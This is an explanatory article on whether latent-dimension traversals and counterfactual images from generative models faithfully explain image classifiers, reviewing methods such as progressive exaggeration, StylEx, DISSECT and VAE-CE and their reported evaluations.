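# Do disentangled latent dimensions faithfully explain image classifiers?

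## How moving along a latent dimension is meant to explain a class

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". It learns its rule from labelled examples, and nobody writes that rule down. One family of methods for recovering the rule uses a second network, a generator, which makes images from a short list of numbers. A researcher changes one of the numbers in small steps and records how the picture and the classifier's score change. If the corners of the mouth rise along with the score for "smiling", this is meant to show that the classifier relies on the mouth. Researchers disagree about when that inference is valid.

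### One face, five scores

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a classifier to tell whether a face is smiling. They used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, which are visible properties that someone can name and measure, such as hair colour. The classifier, whose decisions the researchers wanted to explain, was right on about 89% of images. They then trained a generator of faces, found a direction in its internal code that adds or removes heavy make-up, and recorded the classifier's smile score as they moved faces along that direction.

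Moving a single face five steps along the make-up direction could give a record like the one below. The set-up follows Denton and colleagues, but the scores are hypothetical.

| Step | What a viewer sees | Probability of "smiling" | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | bare face | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| −0.5 | faint make-up | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 0 | the starting face | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| +0.5 | heavier make-up | 0.52 | 0.08 |
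| +1 | heavy make-up, slightly darker hair | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The logit is the classifier's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. With two classes, the conversion is p = 1 / (1 + e^−logit), which compresses differences near 0 and 1, so raising the logit from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. The classifier predicts "smiling" when the probability is at least 0.5, so its prediction for this face changes between step 0 and step +0.5. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes after such an edit.

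To get from one face to a general finding, Denton and colleagues averaged over many. Write z for a face's internal code, G for the generator, d for the make-up direction and f for the classifier's output. Their "score sensitivity" is then

S = E[ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ],

the average change in score when the edit is applied across a sample of faces. A large value means that the score moves consistently one way. A value near zero tells us less than it seems to, because an edit that raises the score on half the faces and lowers it on the rest averages out to nothing. Separate counts of the flips in each direction, which they also plotted, guard against that. They found that scores moved roughly in proportion to the size of the step, and moved more for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. Some of this extra movement may be plain arithmetic, since the same shift in the logit changes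 a probability most when it starts near one half.

### Where the dimension comes from

An encoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, and a generator (or decoder) turns such numbers into an image. The numbers are the image's latent code, and all possible codes make up the latent space. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, gives the example of a network that compresses every picture into three numbers, making each one a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose the black-and-white pictures lie on one side of that space and the coloured ones on the other. Moving a black-and-white picture's point to the other side and decoding it should produce almost the same picture in colour. A latent dimension is either one of the numbers or, as here, a direction that may combine several of them.

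The simplest arrangement is an autoencoder, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input. It copies well, but codes picked at random usually decode to nonsense, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, and that makes it a poor place to go for a walk. The variational autoencoder (VAE) repairs this. Its encoder returns a mean and a spread for each latent number instead of a fixed value, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of each image x:

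log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The expectation term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the encoder's output q(z|x) close to a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve. The two terms must be balanced. Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that if the encoder returns the same bell curve for every image, the code may carry little information about the picture. Moving through the code would then show very little.

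A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Only the generator is needed after training. A basic GAN has no encoder to find the code of a given photograph, so Denton and colleagues trained one afterwards on generated faces whose codes they already knew. They encoded 800 photographs with a given attribute and 800 without it, fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of codes, and took the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the attribute's direction. The make-up direction therefore reflects CelebA's make-up labels and anything else that varies with them.

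Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, using a network trained to predict the noise in a corrupted image. They make excellent images but offer no obvious dimension to move along. When Schaerf took the network's internal states from generating one image and inserted them, layer by layer, into the generation of another, different layers governed structure, content and surface detail, and no single layer captured the whole image. One remedy is the diffusion autoencoder, which adds an encoder whose compact code guides the noise removal. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) pairs this semantic code with a separate noise image that accounts for the remaining variation. This remedy matters because, according to Bender, Kunz and colleagues in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the field has largely moved from VAEs and GANs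 to diffusion and the related technique of flow matching.

### Disentangled, and relevant to what?

The make-up series would be easy to read if only make-up changed in it. A latent space is disentangled, in the sense a traversal needs, when each dimension changes only one attribute. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that researchers have not settled on a definition. Some require the reverse, that each attribute should depend on only one dimension. A latent space can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, if two dimensions both change only hair colour, each gives a clean series of images, but hair colour depends on both.

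The usual way to check what a dimension controls is to vary it, hold the rest fixed and see how the image changes. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) did this with images of handwritten digits and found that, without an extra constraint in training, the dimensions for the digit and its rotation stayed partly mixed. Faces are harder because attributes often occur together, as make-up, long hair and the absence of a beard tend to in CelebA. The generator that Denton and colleagues trained reproduced this pattern, so moving along the make-up direction sometimes also lengthened the hair or removed a beard.

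Many methods also divide the latent code into a part that is relevant to the class and a part that isn't, so that an explanation need only show the relevant part. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, illustrate the split with a classifier that detects colour. Its output changes when the colour factor changes, but not when the shape factor does. In ordinary generators, according to *LeapFactual* (2025), the latent code mixes class-related information with the rest.

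"Relevant to the class" can mean relevant to the classifier's output or to the true labels, and the two meanings lead to different explanations. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues insist on using the classifier's output, because the classifier is what they want to explain. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) deliberately use the labels instead. They compare two sets of medical images, such as healthy brains and brains with tumours, separate what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They make this edit without a classifier. The result can show how the two groups differ in the data, but a classifier trained on those data might use only a small part of that difference, or a scanning artefact that happens to correlate with it.

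### Three kinds of altered image

A traversal, such as the five faces above, is a series of images made by changing one latent dimension step by step while holding the rest fixed.

An interpolation moves from one image's latent values to another's, usually along the straight line z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂, with t running from 0 to 1. Everything that differs between the endpoints may change along the way. In the face interpolations of *Diffusion Autoencoders*, head pose, background and facial attributes change smoothly together, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Interpolation can also test a classifier's consistency. Denton and colleagues sampled new faces along lines between the codes of faces that their classifier labelled as smiling, and it labelled 98% of the new faces as smiling too. This is some evidence that the classifier's outputs do not vary at random between neighbouring codes.

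A counterfactual is an altered version of an image that the classifier assigns to another class. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method as finding the image x̃ that minimises the distance d(x, x̃) from the original x, provided that the classifier's decision flips and x̃ still looks like a member of the data. They doubt that the smallest change is always the best one. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint, scattered and unrelated pixel changes may flip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth alone would be more informative to a viewer.

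In the table, the faces at +0.5 and +1 are counterfactuals for the starting face. Many traversals contain no counterfactuals, because the score changes without crossing the threshold. Counterfactuals can also be made without a latent space. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make them by adjusting pixel values inside a small region until the diagnosis changes.

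### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common visual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that counted most towards the decision. For the smile classifier, it might highlight the lips, but it would not show whether the score rises when they are wider, redder or further apart. Heatmaps show only locations, and size and colour have no location of their own, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) observes. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with skin lesions, where a heatmap can pick out the lesion but not the change in colour, texture or inflammation that would turn "benign" into "malignant". A traversal shows the direction of the change and, with the scores beside it, how much change is needed to alter the decision.

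Heatmaps still have one advantage over traversals, since they are overlaid on the original photograph. A traversal consists of generated images, so the generator's errors become part of the evidence.

### Faithful, plausible, true, useful

An explanation is faithful when the cause it shows for a decision matches what the classifier actually responds to, and plausible when it looks realistic or sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for language software, where researchers had often confused the two, and it applies fairly well to images. Suppose the make-up series looks natural, but the classifier is responding to the hair, which darkened along the way. The series is then plausible but unfaithful. Conversely, an ugly smear across the cheek that reliably flips the answer may be what the classifier responds to,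 and would then be more useful for finding faults than a prettier picture that hides the cause.

Whether an explanation is faithful to a classifier is separate from whether it is true about the world. If the smile classifier responds to make-up, a series that shows this is faithful, although make-up has nothing to do with smiling. Make-up would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the class. In the skin-lesion example of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the shortcut is the ink that surgeons draw on skin. Ink does not make a lesion malignant, so an explanation that showed only jagged borders and uneven colour would be medically sounder. But it would be less faithful to a classifier that had learned to look for ink. Kelly and colleagues argue that someone auditing a medical image classifier should look for edits that match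 no known disease and still produce the answer "diseased".

Usefulness to a viewer is easy to mistake for faithfulness because both can improve people's performance on a task. On real photographs, the smile classifier wrongly labelled 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up as smiling, against 12% of those without. It also missed fewer of the real smiles on faces with heavy make-up, 4% against 10%. Someone who concluded from the traversal that the classifier labels made-up faces as smiling too readily would have learned something correct and useful, even if the classifier was responding only to the hair. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would be better at spotting errors, but the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

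They also think we should ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs, rather than seek a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation is simpler than the network it describes and so will fail somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

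### Three questions and four views

Score sensitivity and the flip rate measure whether the output changes, without human judgement. In the smile case, the output does change.

Denton and colleagues saw two possible explanations for a large shift in score. The classifier may respond to the attribute that the direction is named after, or to something else that the edit changed. To tell these apart, they proposed asking people which attributes they see changing, but left a large study of that kind for later. People can only report what they see in the images, not whether the classifier used it.

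The answer also depends on how broadly each attribute is defined. Denton and colleagues counted the change in hair colour along their age direction as part of looking older. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats grey hair that appears with age as a possible failure to isolate age, and suggests giving the generator both attributes to encourage their separation. For a classifier that responds only to grey hair, a series of images showing both changes would be acceptable under the broad definition of "age" but not the narrow one.

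A viewer can draw the wrong conclusion even from a clean series of images that shows a real cause. Someone who sees lips redden as the score rises may report that the classifier responds to lipstick, that it responds to parted lips, or that it has learned what a smile is. A correct conclusion may still describe only a small part of the classifier's behaviour. Coverage is how much of that behaviour a set of dimensions accounts for.

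Researchers have taken four positions on how far such images can be trusted. DISSECT and *Explaining in Style*, which introduces StylEx, train the generator using the classifier under test, so that the generator's dimensions show what the classifier uses. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) instead builds the classifier on the same dimensions that the explanation displays. Bender and colleagues (2026) take directions from a frozen encoder, which is no longer being trained, and test each direction separately by checking whether the edited image flips the classifier's decision. Sceptics, including Kelly and colleagues, reply that this kind of method explains one black box with another, and that a changed output need not reveal the classifier's reasons.

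## The view that a generator trained against the classifier shows what it uses

An ordinary generator learns to make realistic pictures without any information about which details matter to the classifier being tested, so it may leave out the details that decide the class. If a disease appears in an eye photograph as a few faint spots, a generator can omit the spots and still make convincing eyes, and traversing its latent dimensions will then not reveal that the classifier uses the spots. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups proposed fixing this by including the classifier's output in the generator's training. The classifier stays fixed and scores each generated image, and the generator's loss rises when the score differs from the intended one.

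### Progressive exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator that takes a photograph x and a requested change δ in the classifier's probability f(x). It should return an altered photograph, I(x, δ), for which

f(I(x, δ)) ≈ f(x) + δ.

Requesting larger and larger changes gives a series of images that crosses the decision boundary. There is only one control, so everything the generator associates with the class changes together.

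Training enforces this with several losses. A discriminator assesses whether each image looks real given its intended score, with the range from 0 to 1 divided into equal bins. A KL term penalises differences between the requested probability and the one the classifier returns. Reconstruction terms penalise changes to the image when none were requested, and failures to restore the original when an edit is undone. The method needs the classifier's output and its gradient (how the output responds to small changes in each pixel), but not knowledge of its architecture.

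The best test used chest X-rays and a classifier for cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart. The generator had no labels for heart size. Singla and colleagues outlined the hearts with a separate network and found that average heart size rose with the requested score. The change was highly significant both for healthy X-rays edited towards disease and for diseased ones edited towards health. Hearts edited to look healthy were close in size to real healthy hearts, but those edited to look diseased still differed in size from real diseased hearts (p < 0.01). The generator also had trouble preserving finer anatomy, such as the shape of the collar bones, so the edits changed more than heart size.

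This result agrees with the medical definition of the disease, but it is weaker evidence of what the classifier uses. Real X-rays showing large hearts tend to get high scores, so a generator that learned only this association would also enlarge the heart.

A second test examined the classifier's own rule more directly. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on CelebA faces chosen so that everyone smiling was male, and another on a balanced set. They then used a separate gender classifier to count how often an edit changed the apparent gender. Removing a smile changed it in 35% of images for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. Adding a smile changed it in 12% and 7%, respectively. The explanations therefore reflected the bias, but most edited faces kept their apparent gender. Either the biased classifier relied on gender only a little, or the generator showed too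 little of that reliance, and we can't tell which from these counts. Paid online workers chose "smile and gender" over "smile" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's image series.

Tying the generator to the classifier also reduced image quality. For a classifier of young and old faces, removing the KL term improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 53.4 to 44.9. The share of edited faces that a face-recognition network matched to the original person rose from 72% to 99%, perhaps because the generator was changing the faces less.

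### Causal influence as a training objective

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave the approach a mathematical footing. With α for the class-relevant factors in the latent code, β for the rest and Y for the classifier's output, they train the generator g to maximise

I(α; Y) + λ · D( p(g(α, β)), p(X) ).

The first term is the mutual information between α and Y, which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. The second term measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data X, and λ is its weight.

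Mutual information usually measures association, which doesn't imply causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that in their model, the mutual information between α and Y equals a causal quantity called information flow, which measures how much Y changes when someone sets α by hand. The two are equal because the model draws α and β independently and nothing else influences α, so observing a value of α tells us the same about Y as setting α to that value. This causal interpretation depends on their modelling choices, as they note. It also concerns α itself, a number inside the generator, and doesn't establish which visible attribute carries the effect from α to Y.

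Training a generator against the classifier provably gives the right answer in a simple case, where the classifier scores an input x by a weighted sum a·x and the generator is also linear. The best direction for α is then proportional to a, so moving along it changes exactly what the classifier measures.

The proof assumes that the features in the data are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true of photographs. If the features instead have covariance matrix Σ, and the generator must reproduce Σ, the same reasoning gives Σa as the best direction. For example, if make-up and hair length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the classifier uses only make-up, then a = (1, 0) and Σa = (1, 0.6). The generator lengthens hair by 0.6 units for each unit of make-up it adds, although the classifier ignores hair. Giving the data term less weight would move the direction back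 towards a, but the images would look less like the data. Progressive exaggeration can have the same problem, because its discriminator rewards whatever usually accompanies a given score.

A second example shows why several factors may have the same effect. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, a small λ makes both α factors point in the direction that raises the score fastest, while a larger λ makes them point in different directions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore choose the settings in stages. They start with only β factors and add more until the generator fits the data, then convert them into α factors one at a time until the influence on Y stops growing.

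On handwritten 3s and 8s, this procedure gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, while changing the β factors altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the classifier's output. On pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, there were two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α value with a random one sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, while replacing a β value hardly affected it. The procedure therefore separated relevant from irrelevant factors, at least on small, simple images.

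### How StylEx trains its generator

*Explaining in Style* applied the idea to large, realistic photographs with a method called StylEx. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its latent code into a long list of "style" numbers before generating the image. Earlier work had found that individual numbers in this list, known as StyleSpace, often control single attributes. But nothing in StyleGAN2's ordinary training makes any of them correspond to the attributes that a particular classifier uses.

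StylEx adds an encoder and appends the classifier's output C(x) to the code of each photograph x. The generator turns the result into style numbers and then into a copy of the photograph, x′. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together on the sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The adversarial loss, L_adv, rewards images that the discriminator takes for real. The regularisation term, L_reg, comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the latent space to change the picture by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, compares the copy with the original pixel by pixel, by a measure of perceptual similarity, and by checking that both give the same code when encoded. The classifier loss is

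L_cls = KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) ),

which compares the classifier's output on the copy with its output on the original. Suppose the classifier gives an eye photograph a 0.9 probability of disease. If the copy scores 0.85, the loss is about 0.01. If the copy has lost some of the signs of disease and scores 0.5, the loss is about 0.51, even when the two pictures look almost identical to a person.

StylEx's classifier loss applies to the generator's reconstructions of images, before any edits to the latent dimensions. The loss makes the generator keep the details that the classifier needs, but it doesn't require any single dimension to hold one of them. StylEx relies on StyleSpace already being disentangled to separate those details into individual dimensions.

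### The search for attributes

A StyleGAN2 has thousands of style numbers, so StylEx uses a search procedure, AttFind, to find the few that matter. AttFind starts from a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the class of interest, such as "dog".

1. For every image, change each style number in turn, once upwards and once downwards, and record the change in the logit for "dog".
2. Average these changes over all the images. Discard any style number that raises the logit in both directions, since its effect is inconsistent.
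3. Select the style number and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images on which that change alone raised the logit by more than a set threshold, because they now count as explained.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list has reached its planned length.

Removing the explained images in step 4 helps the search find attributes that matter only for a minority of images. To explain a single photograph, a user can rank the selected attributes by their effect on it, or combine them one by one until the predicted class changes. For one photograph of a sick leaf, three attributes that each had a small effect changed the predicted class when combined.

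The main quantitative test measured how many of 1,000 random images for each classifier changed class when up to ten attributes changed. The comparison generator was an ordinary StyleGAN2, searched with the same AttFind procedure.

| Classifier | Flip rate, ordinary generator | Flip rate, generator trained with the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retina, diabetic macular oedema or not | 0.0% | 100% |
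| Leaves, sick or healthy | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The retina result is the strongest evidence for this view. Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, leaves small, local signs. When the generator was trained without the classifier, it produced only eyes that were classified as healthy, so AttFind had no signs of disease to find. Anyone using that generator might have concluded that the classifier responded to nothing visible. Training with the classifier also brought a large gain on images of leaves, where sick and healthy examples differ in small details.

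Training the generator with the classifier brought almost no gain on faces. An ordinary face generator already depicts glasses, grey hair and thick eyebrows, because faces without such details would not look real. The method used to search for relevant style numbers mattered much more. When *Explaining in Style* selected them by an older method, which compares their values between labelled groups, changing them flipped only 16.9% of perceived ages. AttFind flipped 93.0% with the same kind of ordinary generator. Much of the research in this field uses faces, so experiments on faces alone may be a poor test of the benefit of training with the classifier.

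Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten attributes were too few, and it took 40 to flip the classifier's answer on 94% of the images. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a decision depends on many attributes, each contributing a little. A high flip rate means that the selected attributes are together enough to change the answer, but each may still change more than one thing, and the classifier may also use others.

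Independent checks have been incomplete. In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues rebuilt the system in other software, using the one trained model that the StylEx team had released. They recovered the same four leading attributes for perceived age: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. They could not test whether training with the classifier helps, because that would have required training several generators. The StylEx team had no training code to share and told them that one model took about a week to train on eight graphics processors. When van de Geijn and colleagues trained small models of their own, training was erratic, and the only model that converged used a classifier that always gave the same answer.

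A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets at lower resolution. It found that the attributes were distinct and sufficient to change predictions, although its poorer image quality makes its numbers hard to compare with the originals. FID also worsened as more attributes changed at once. The flip rates in the table are based on up to ten changes per image, so some flips may come from images that no longer look much like the data. The only evidence for the jump from 0% to 100% on retinas is still the original experiment.

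### DISSECT and the problem of several causes

Progressive exaggeration has one control, and StylEx searches for separate ones in StyleSpace. DISSECT, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, trains its generator to keep the controls separate. The generator takes a photograph, a target probability α and the index k of a latent dimension. For every k, it should produce an image that the classifier scores at α, but each k should change the photograph in a different way. One dimension might raise the classifier's score for malignancy by roughening a skin lesion's border, and another by changing the lesion's colour.

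Most of the losses follow progressive exaggeration. The new part is a disentangler, a network R that receives an original and an edited image and guesses which dimension produced the edit. Its loss is

L_r = CE( k, R(x, x̄ₖ) ) + CE( k, R(x̄ₖ, x̃ₖ) ),

where CE is cross-entropy, which is small when R gives the correct dimension a high probability. Here x̄ₖ is the image after editing along dimension k, and x̃ₖ is the same image after a second edit has returned it to its starting score. The generator and the disentangler train together to reduce this loss, so the generator does better when its dimensions are easy to tell apart. Nobody needs to name or label the attributes.

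Dimensions can be easy to tell apart without being disentangled. A dimension that always changed hair colour and skin tone together would satisfy R, as long as no other dimension did the same.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues evaluate the images on five qualities:

- **Importance** asks whether the classifier's score follows the target. They report, among other measures, the correlation between the two and the counterfactual accuracy, which is the share of edited images that the classifier places in the intended class. The same classifier trains the generator and judges the result, a circularity that critics of these methods have attacked.
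- **Distinctness** is the success of a new network, trained afterwards, at guessing which dimension produced an edit.
- **Realism** combines FID with the success of another new network at telling generated images from real ones. For that network 50%, or pure guessing, is the ideal.
- **Substitutability** is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones.
- **Stability** measures how much the explanation changes after someone adds a little random noise to the original image.

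The cleanest experiment used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which the researchers control every factor. They trained a classifier to output "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. The output therefore has two known causes, and a good method with two dimensions should find both. The comparison methods included EPE (progressive exaggeration) and EPE-mod, which adds a choice of dimension to EPE but has no disentangler. Another was βTCVAE-mod, a VAE designed for disentanglement, with an extra term that favors dimensions that change the classifier's output.

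| Method | Correlation of target and score | Counterfactual accuracy | Distinctness (accuracy) | Substitutability (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| βTCVAE-mod | 0.5 | 50.0% | 100% | 36.4% |
| EPE | 0.8 | 98.4% | one dimension only | 99.2% |
| EPE-mod | 0.9 | 99.7% | 45.3% | 91.0% |
| DISSECT | 0.8 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

The VAE's dimensions were perfectly distinguishable but explained nothing about the classifier, even though the VAE's training included it. Half the edits aimed at "yes" and half at "no", so a classifier that never changed its answer would give a 50% success rate. None of the edits aimed at "yes" succeeded. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried many versions of the extra loss term but could hardly ever get the classifier's score to rise steadily along a dimension. Adding the classifier's signal to a generator's loss is evidently not enough by itself, and how it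 enters the training matters.

EPE-mod failed in the opposite way. It matched or slightly beat DISSECT on correlation and counterfactual accuracy, but both of its dimensions changed the same colour. Someone who looked only at Importance would have rated it excellent without learning that there was a second cause. DISSECT found both causes, with one dimension turning the floor cyan and the other turning the object red.

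Substitutability is an ambiguous sign of whether a generator has missed part of the classifier's rule. A classifier trained on EPE-mod's images recognised only 52.5% of the real "yes" scenes, as one might expect if half the rule were missing. But plain EPE also found only one of the two causes, and a classifier trained on its images recognised all of the real "yes" scenes.

DISSECT's perfect Distinctness score means that its dimensions produce different-looking edits, which need not correspond to different reasons. For scenes with a red object and no cyan floor, the researchers asked for edits from "yes" to "no". One dimension turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. A network can easily tell these colors apart, but both edits remove the same cause, the red object.

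### Skin lesions and smiles

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a program to draw SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 skin images. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, jagged, unevenly coloured or large, and surgical ink appears more often beside melanomas. With five dimensions, DISSECT reached 97.8% counterfactual accuracy and 81.0% Substitutability, compared with 95.3% and 74.3% for EPE-mod.

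The network identified the correct dimension in 74.6% of DISSECT's edits but only 0.7% of EPE-mod's, although their Distinctness accuracies also look fairly close, at 96.0% and 85.1%. A third method scored the same 85.1% with no correct identifications, so a network apparently gets that accuracy by never predicting a dimension.

Four of DISSECT's dimensions corresponded to colour, diameter, asymmetry and border. The fifth showed the surgical ink, which none of the other methods revealed, but it also changed the lesion's colour. A viewer could notice the ink and suspect a shortcut, but could not tell from the images alone how much of the change in score came from the ink and how much from the colour, which is a legitimate sign of melanoma.

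For real photographs, the researchers trained a smile classifier on a subset of CelebA in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. DISSECT, with two dimensions, mainly lightened the hair along one and added a fringe along the other. EPE-mod again used both dimensions for the same change. Counterfactual accuracy was similar, at 99.2% for DISSECT and 99.5% for EPE-mod, but Distinctness was 95.0% for DISSECT and 18.7% for EPE-mod. DISSECT's images were slightly more realistic on this dataset, with an FID of 11.1 against 13.3, but less stable under noise both here and on SynthDerm.

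DISSECT can also score well on one of the two qualities and badly on the other. On CelebA, raising the weight of the disentangler loss from 0 to 1 took Distinctness from 19% to 96% and left counterfactual accuracy near 99%. At a weight of 10, Distinctness was still 96%, but counterfactual accuracy had dropped to 52%, and a network could recognise the generated images 98% of the time. The generator's dimensions now looked different in ways that had little to do with the classifier. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the weight by inspecting sample images and training curves. They also fixed the number of dimensions to suit each experiment, using two where there were two planted causes, but someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know how many to use.

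Target and score could correlate strongly even when the images were not realistic. A smaller generator made images that a network classified as artificial 99% of the time, but the correlation was still 0.82, and the dimensions stayed almost perfectly distinguishable. A full-sized generator trained without any of the explanation losses made realistic images, but its correlation was zero.

High Importance together with high Distinctness is better evidence than either alone, since each detects a failure that the other misses. But the two together don't establish faithfulness, because they can't rule out two dimensions that remove the same cause, like the orange and violet objects, or one dimension that mixes a shortcut with a proper sign of disease. We can judge the explanation correct on 3D Shapes because the researchers wrote the rule themselves. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that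 DISSECT may not find all of a classifier's biases and that some dimensions may not mean anything to a person.

### What later work kept

Medical researchers kept the training method but made weaker claims about its results. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. The researchers strengthened the link to the classifier by requiring the generator's copy of an image to produce similar activations inside the classifier, as well as a similar output. But they present the attributes as hypotheses about what correlates with the classifier's predictions, and say that the method was not designed to infer causality. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discusses what each attribute might be.

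Some of the attributes were unrelated to physiology. Eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin, and underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality. A hospital should know about both associations before using such a classifier, but further tests are needed to establish that the classifier responds to the make-up or the exposure itself.

Other methods do without a specially trained generator. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) argues that StylEx needs a new GAN for every classifier and finds only a limited range of attributes, so it uses existing text-to-image diffusion models instead. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) starts with an existing style-based generator and a set of editing directions derived from text. Only then does it use the classifier, to search for the combination of edit strengths that changes the prediction. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals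 and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise finds the StyleSpace values of a given face and alters them to change the output of classifiers for youth, attractiveness, gender and smiling.

For faces, the StylEx flip rates support using a ready-made generator, since it did nearly as well as the one trained against the classifier. The retina experiment suggests that this may not hold for other kinds of images. Before relying on a ready-made generator, a researcher can use it to reconstruct a sample of real images and check that the classifier gives the copies the same scores as the originals. If the scores differ, the generator has probably lost something that the classifier uses.

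## The view that the classifier should be built on the dimensions it shows

Training a generator against a classifier brings the two networks closer together but leaves them separate. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, describe a practical problem with this separation. If a doctor finds an explanation unreasonable, nobody can tell whether the classifier has learned a bad rule or the explanation has misrepresented a good one. The paper proposes a single model that reduces an image to a few latent dimensions, predicts the class from them and displays them as its explanation. On this view, the explanation cannot misrepresent the model because the model predicts the class from the values it displays.

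The remedy works only for classifiers designed this way from the start. A hospital that already uses a diagnostic network would have to replace it, and the new model's explanations would not reveal how the old one made its diagnoses.

### How VAE-CE divides the latent code

Poels and Menkovski split classification into two steps, from image to "concepts" (their word for attributes) and from concepts to class. One encoder turns the image into z_y, eight numbers meant to hold everything relevant to the class. A second encoder produces z_x, eight numbers for everything else, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. The decoder reconstructs the image from all sixteen numbers, but the classifier receives only z_y.

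Training minimises

L = β_y·KL_y + β_x·KL_x + reconstruction error + α·CE(y | z_y) − α·CE(y | z_x).

The KL terms are those of an ordinary VAE, one for each half of the code. Each CE term is the cross-entropy of a small network that predicts the label y from one half. The minus sign in front of the last term represents gradient reversal. A small network learns to predict the label from z_x as usual, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the prediction worse. Over training, this should remove class information from z_x and leave all of it in z_y.

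Class information mostly stayed out of z_x, the half of the latent representation that the explanation never changes. When Poels and Menkovski trained a new linear classifier on z_x alone, it classified about 18% of images correctly, both on their synthetic data and on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Guessing would give about 10%, since both datasets have ten classes. A little class information therefore remains in z_x, and a more powerful classifier might recover more of it.

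### Teaching a network what one change looks like

VAE-CE uses a change discriminator to put each concept in its own dimension, which separating relevant from irrelevant information doesn't do. The discriminator is a network that takes two images and predicts whether exactly one concept differs between them.

In these experiments, each concept is a line. The synthetic data consist of ten invented characters, each made from some of eight possible lines and distorted to look handwritten. Poels and Menkovski made 100,000 pairs of images by hiding lines. A pair was a good example if its two images differed by one line, and a bad example if they differed by none or several. They trained the change discriminator on these pairs before the main training, and it judged 96.4% of test pairs correctly.

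It then guides the main training, which repeats four steps:

1. Encode two different images, a and b, and keep the z_x of b.
2. Build two new z_y codes by taking each dimension at random from a or b, so that the two codes differ in only one dimension.
3. Decode both codes with the same z_x.
4. Adjust the encoders and decoder so that the change discriminator sees a single change between the two pictures, and an ordinary GAN discriminator takes both for real.

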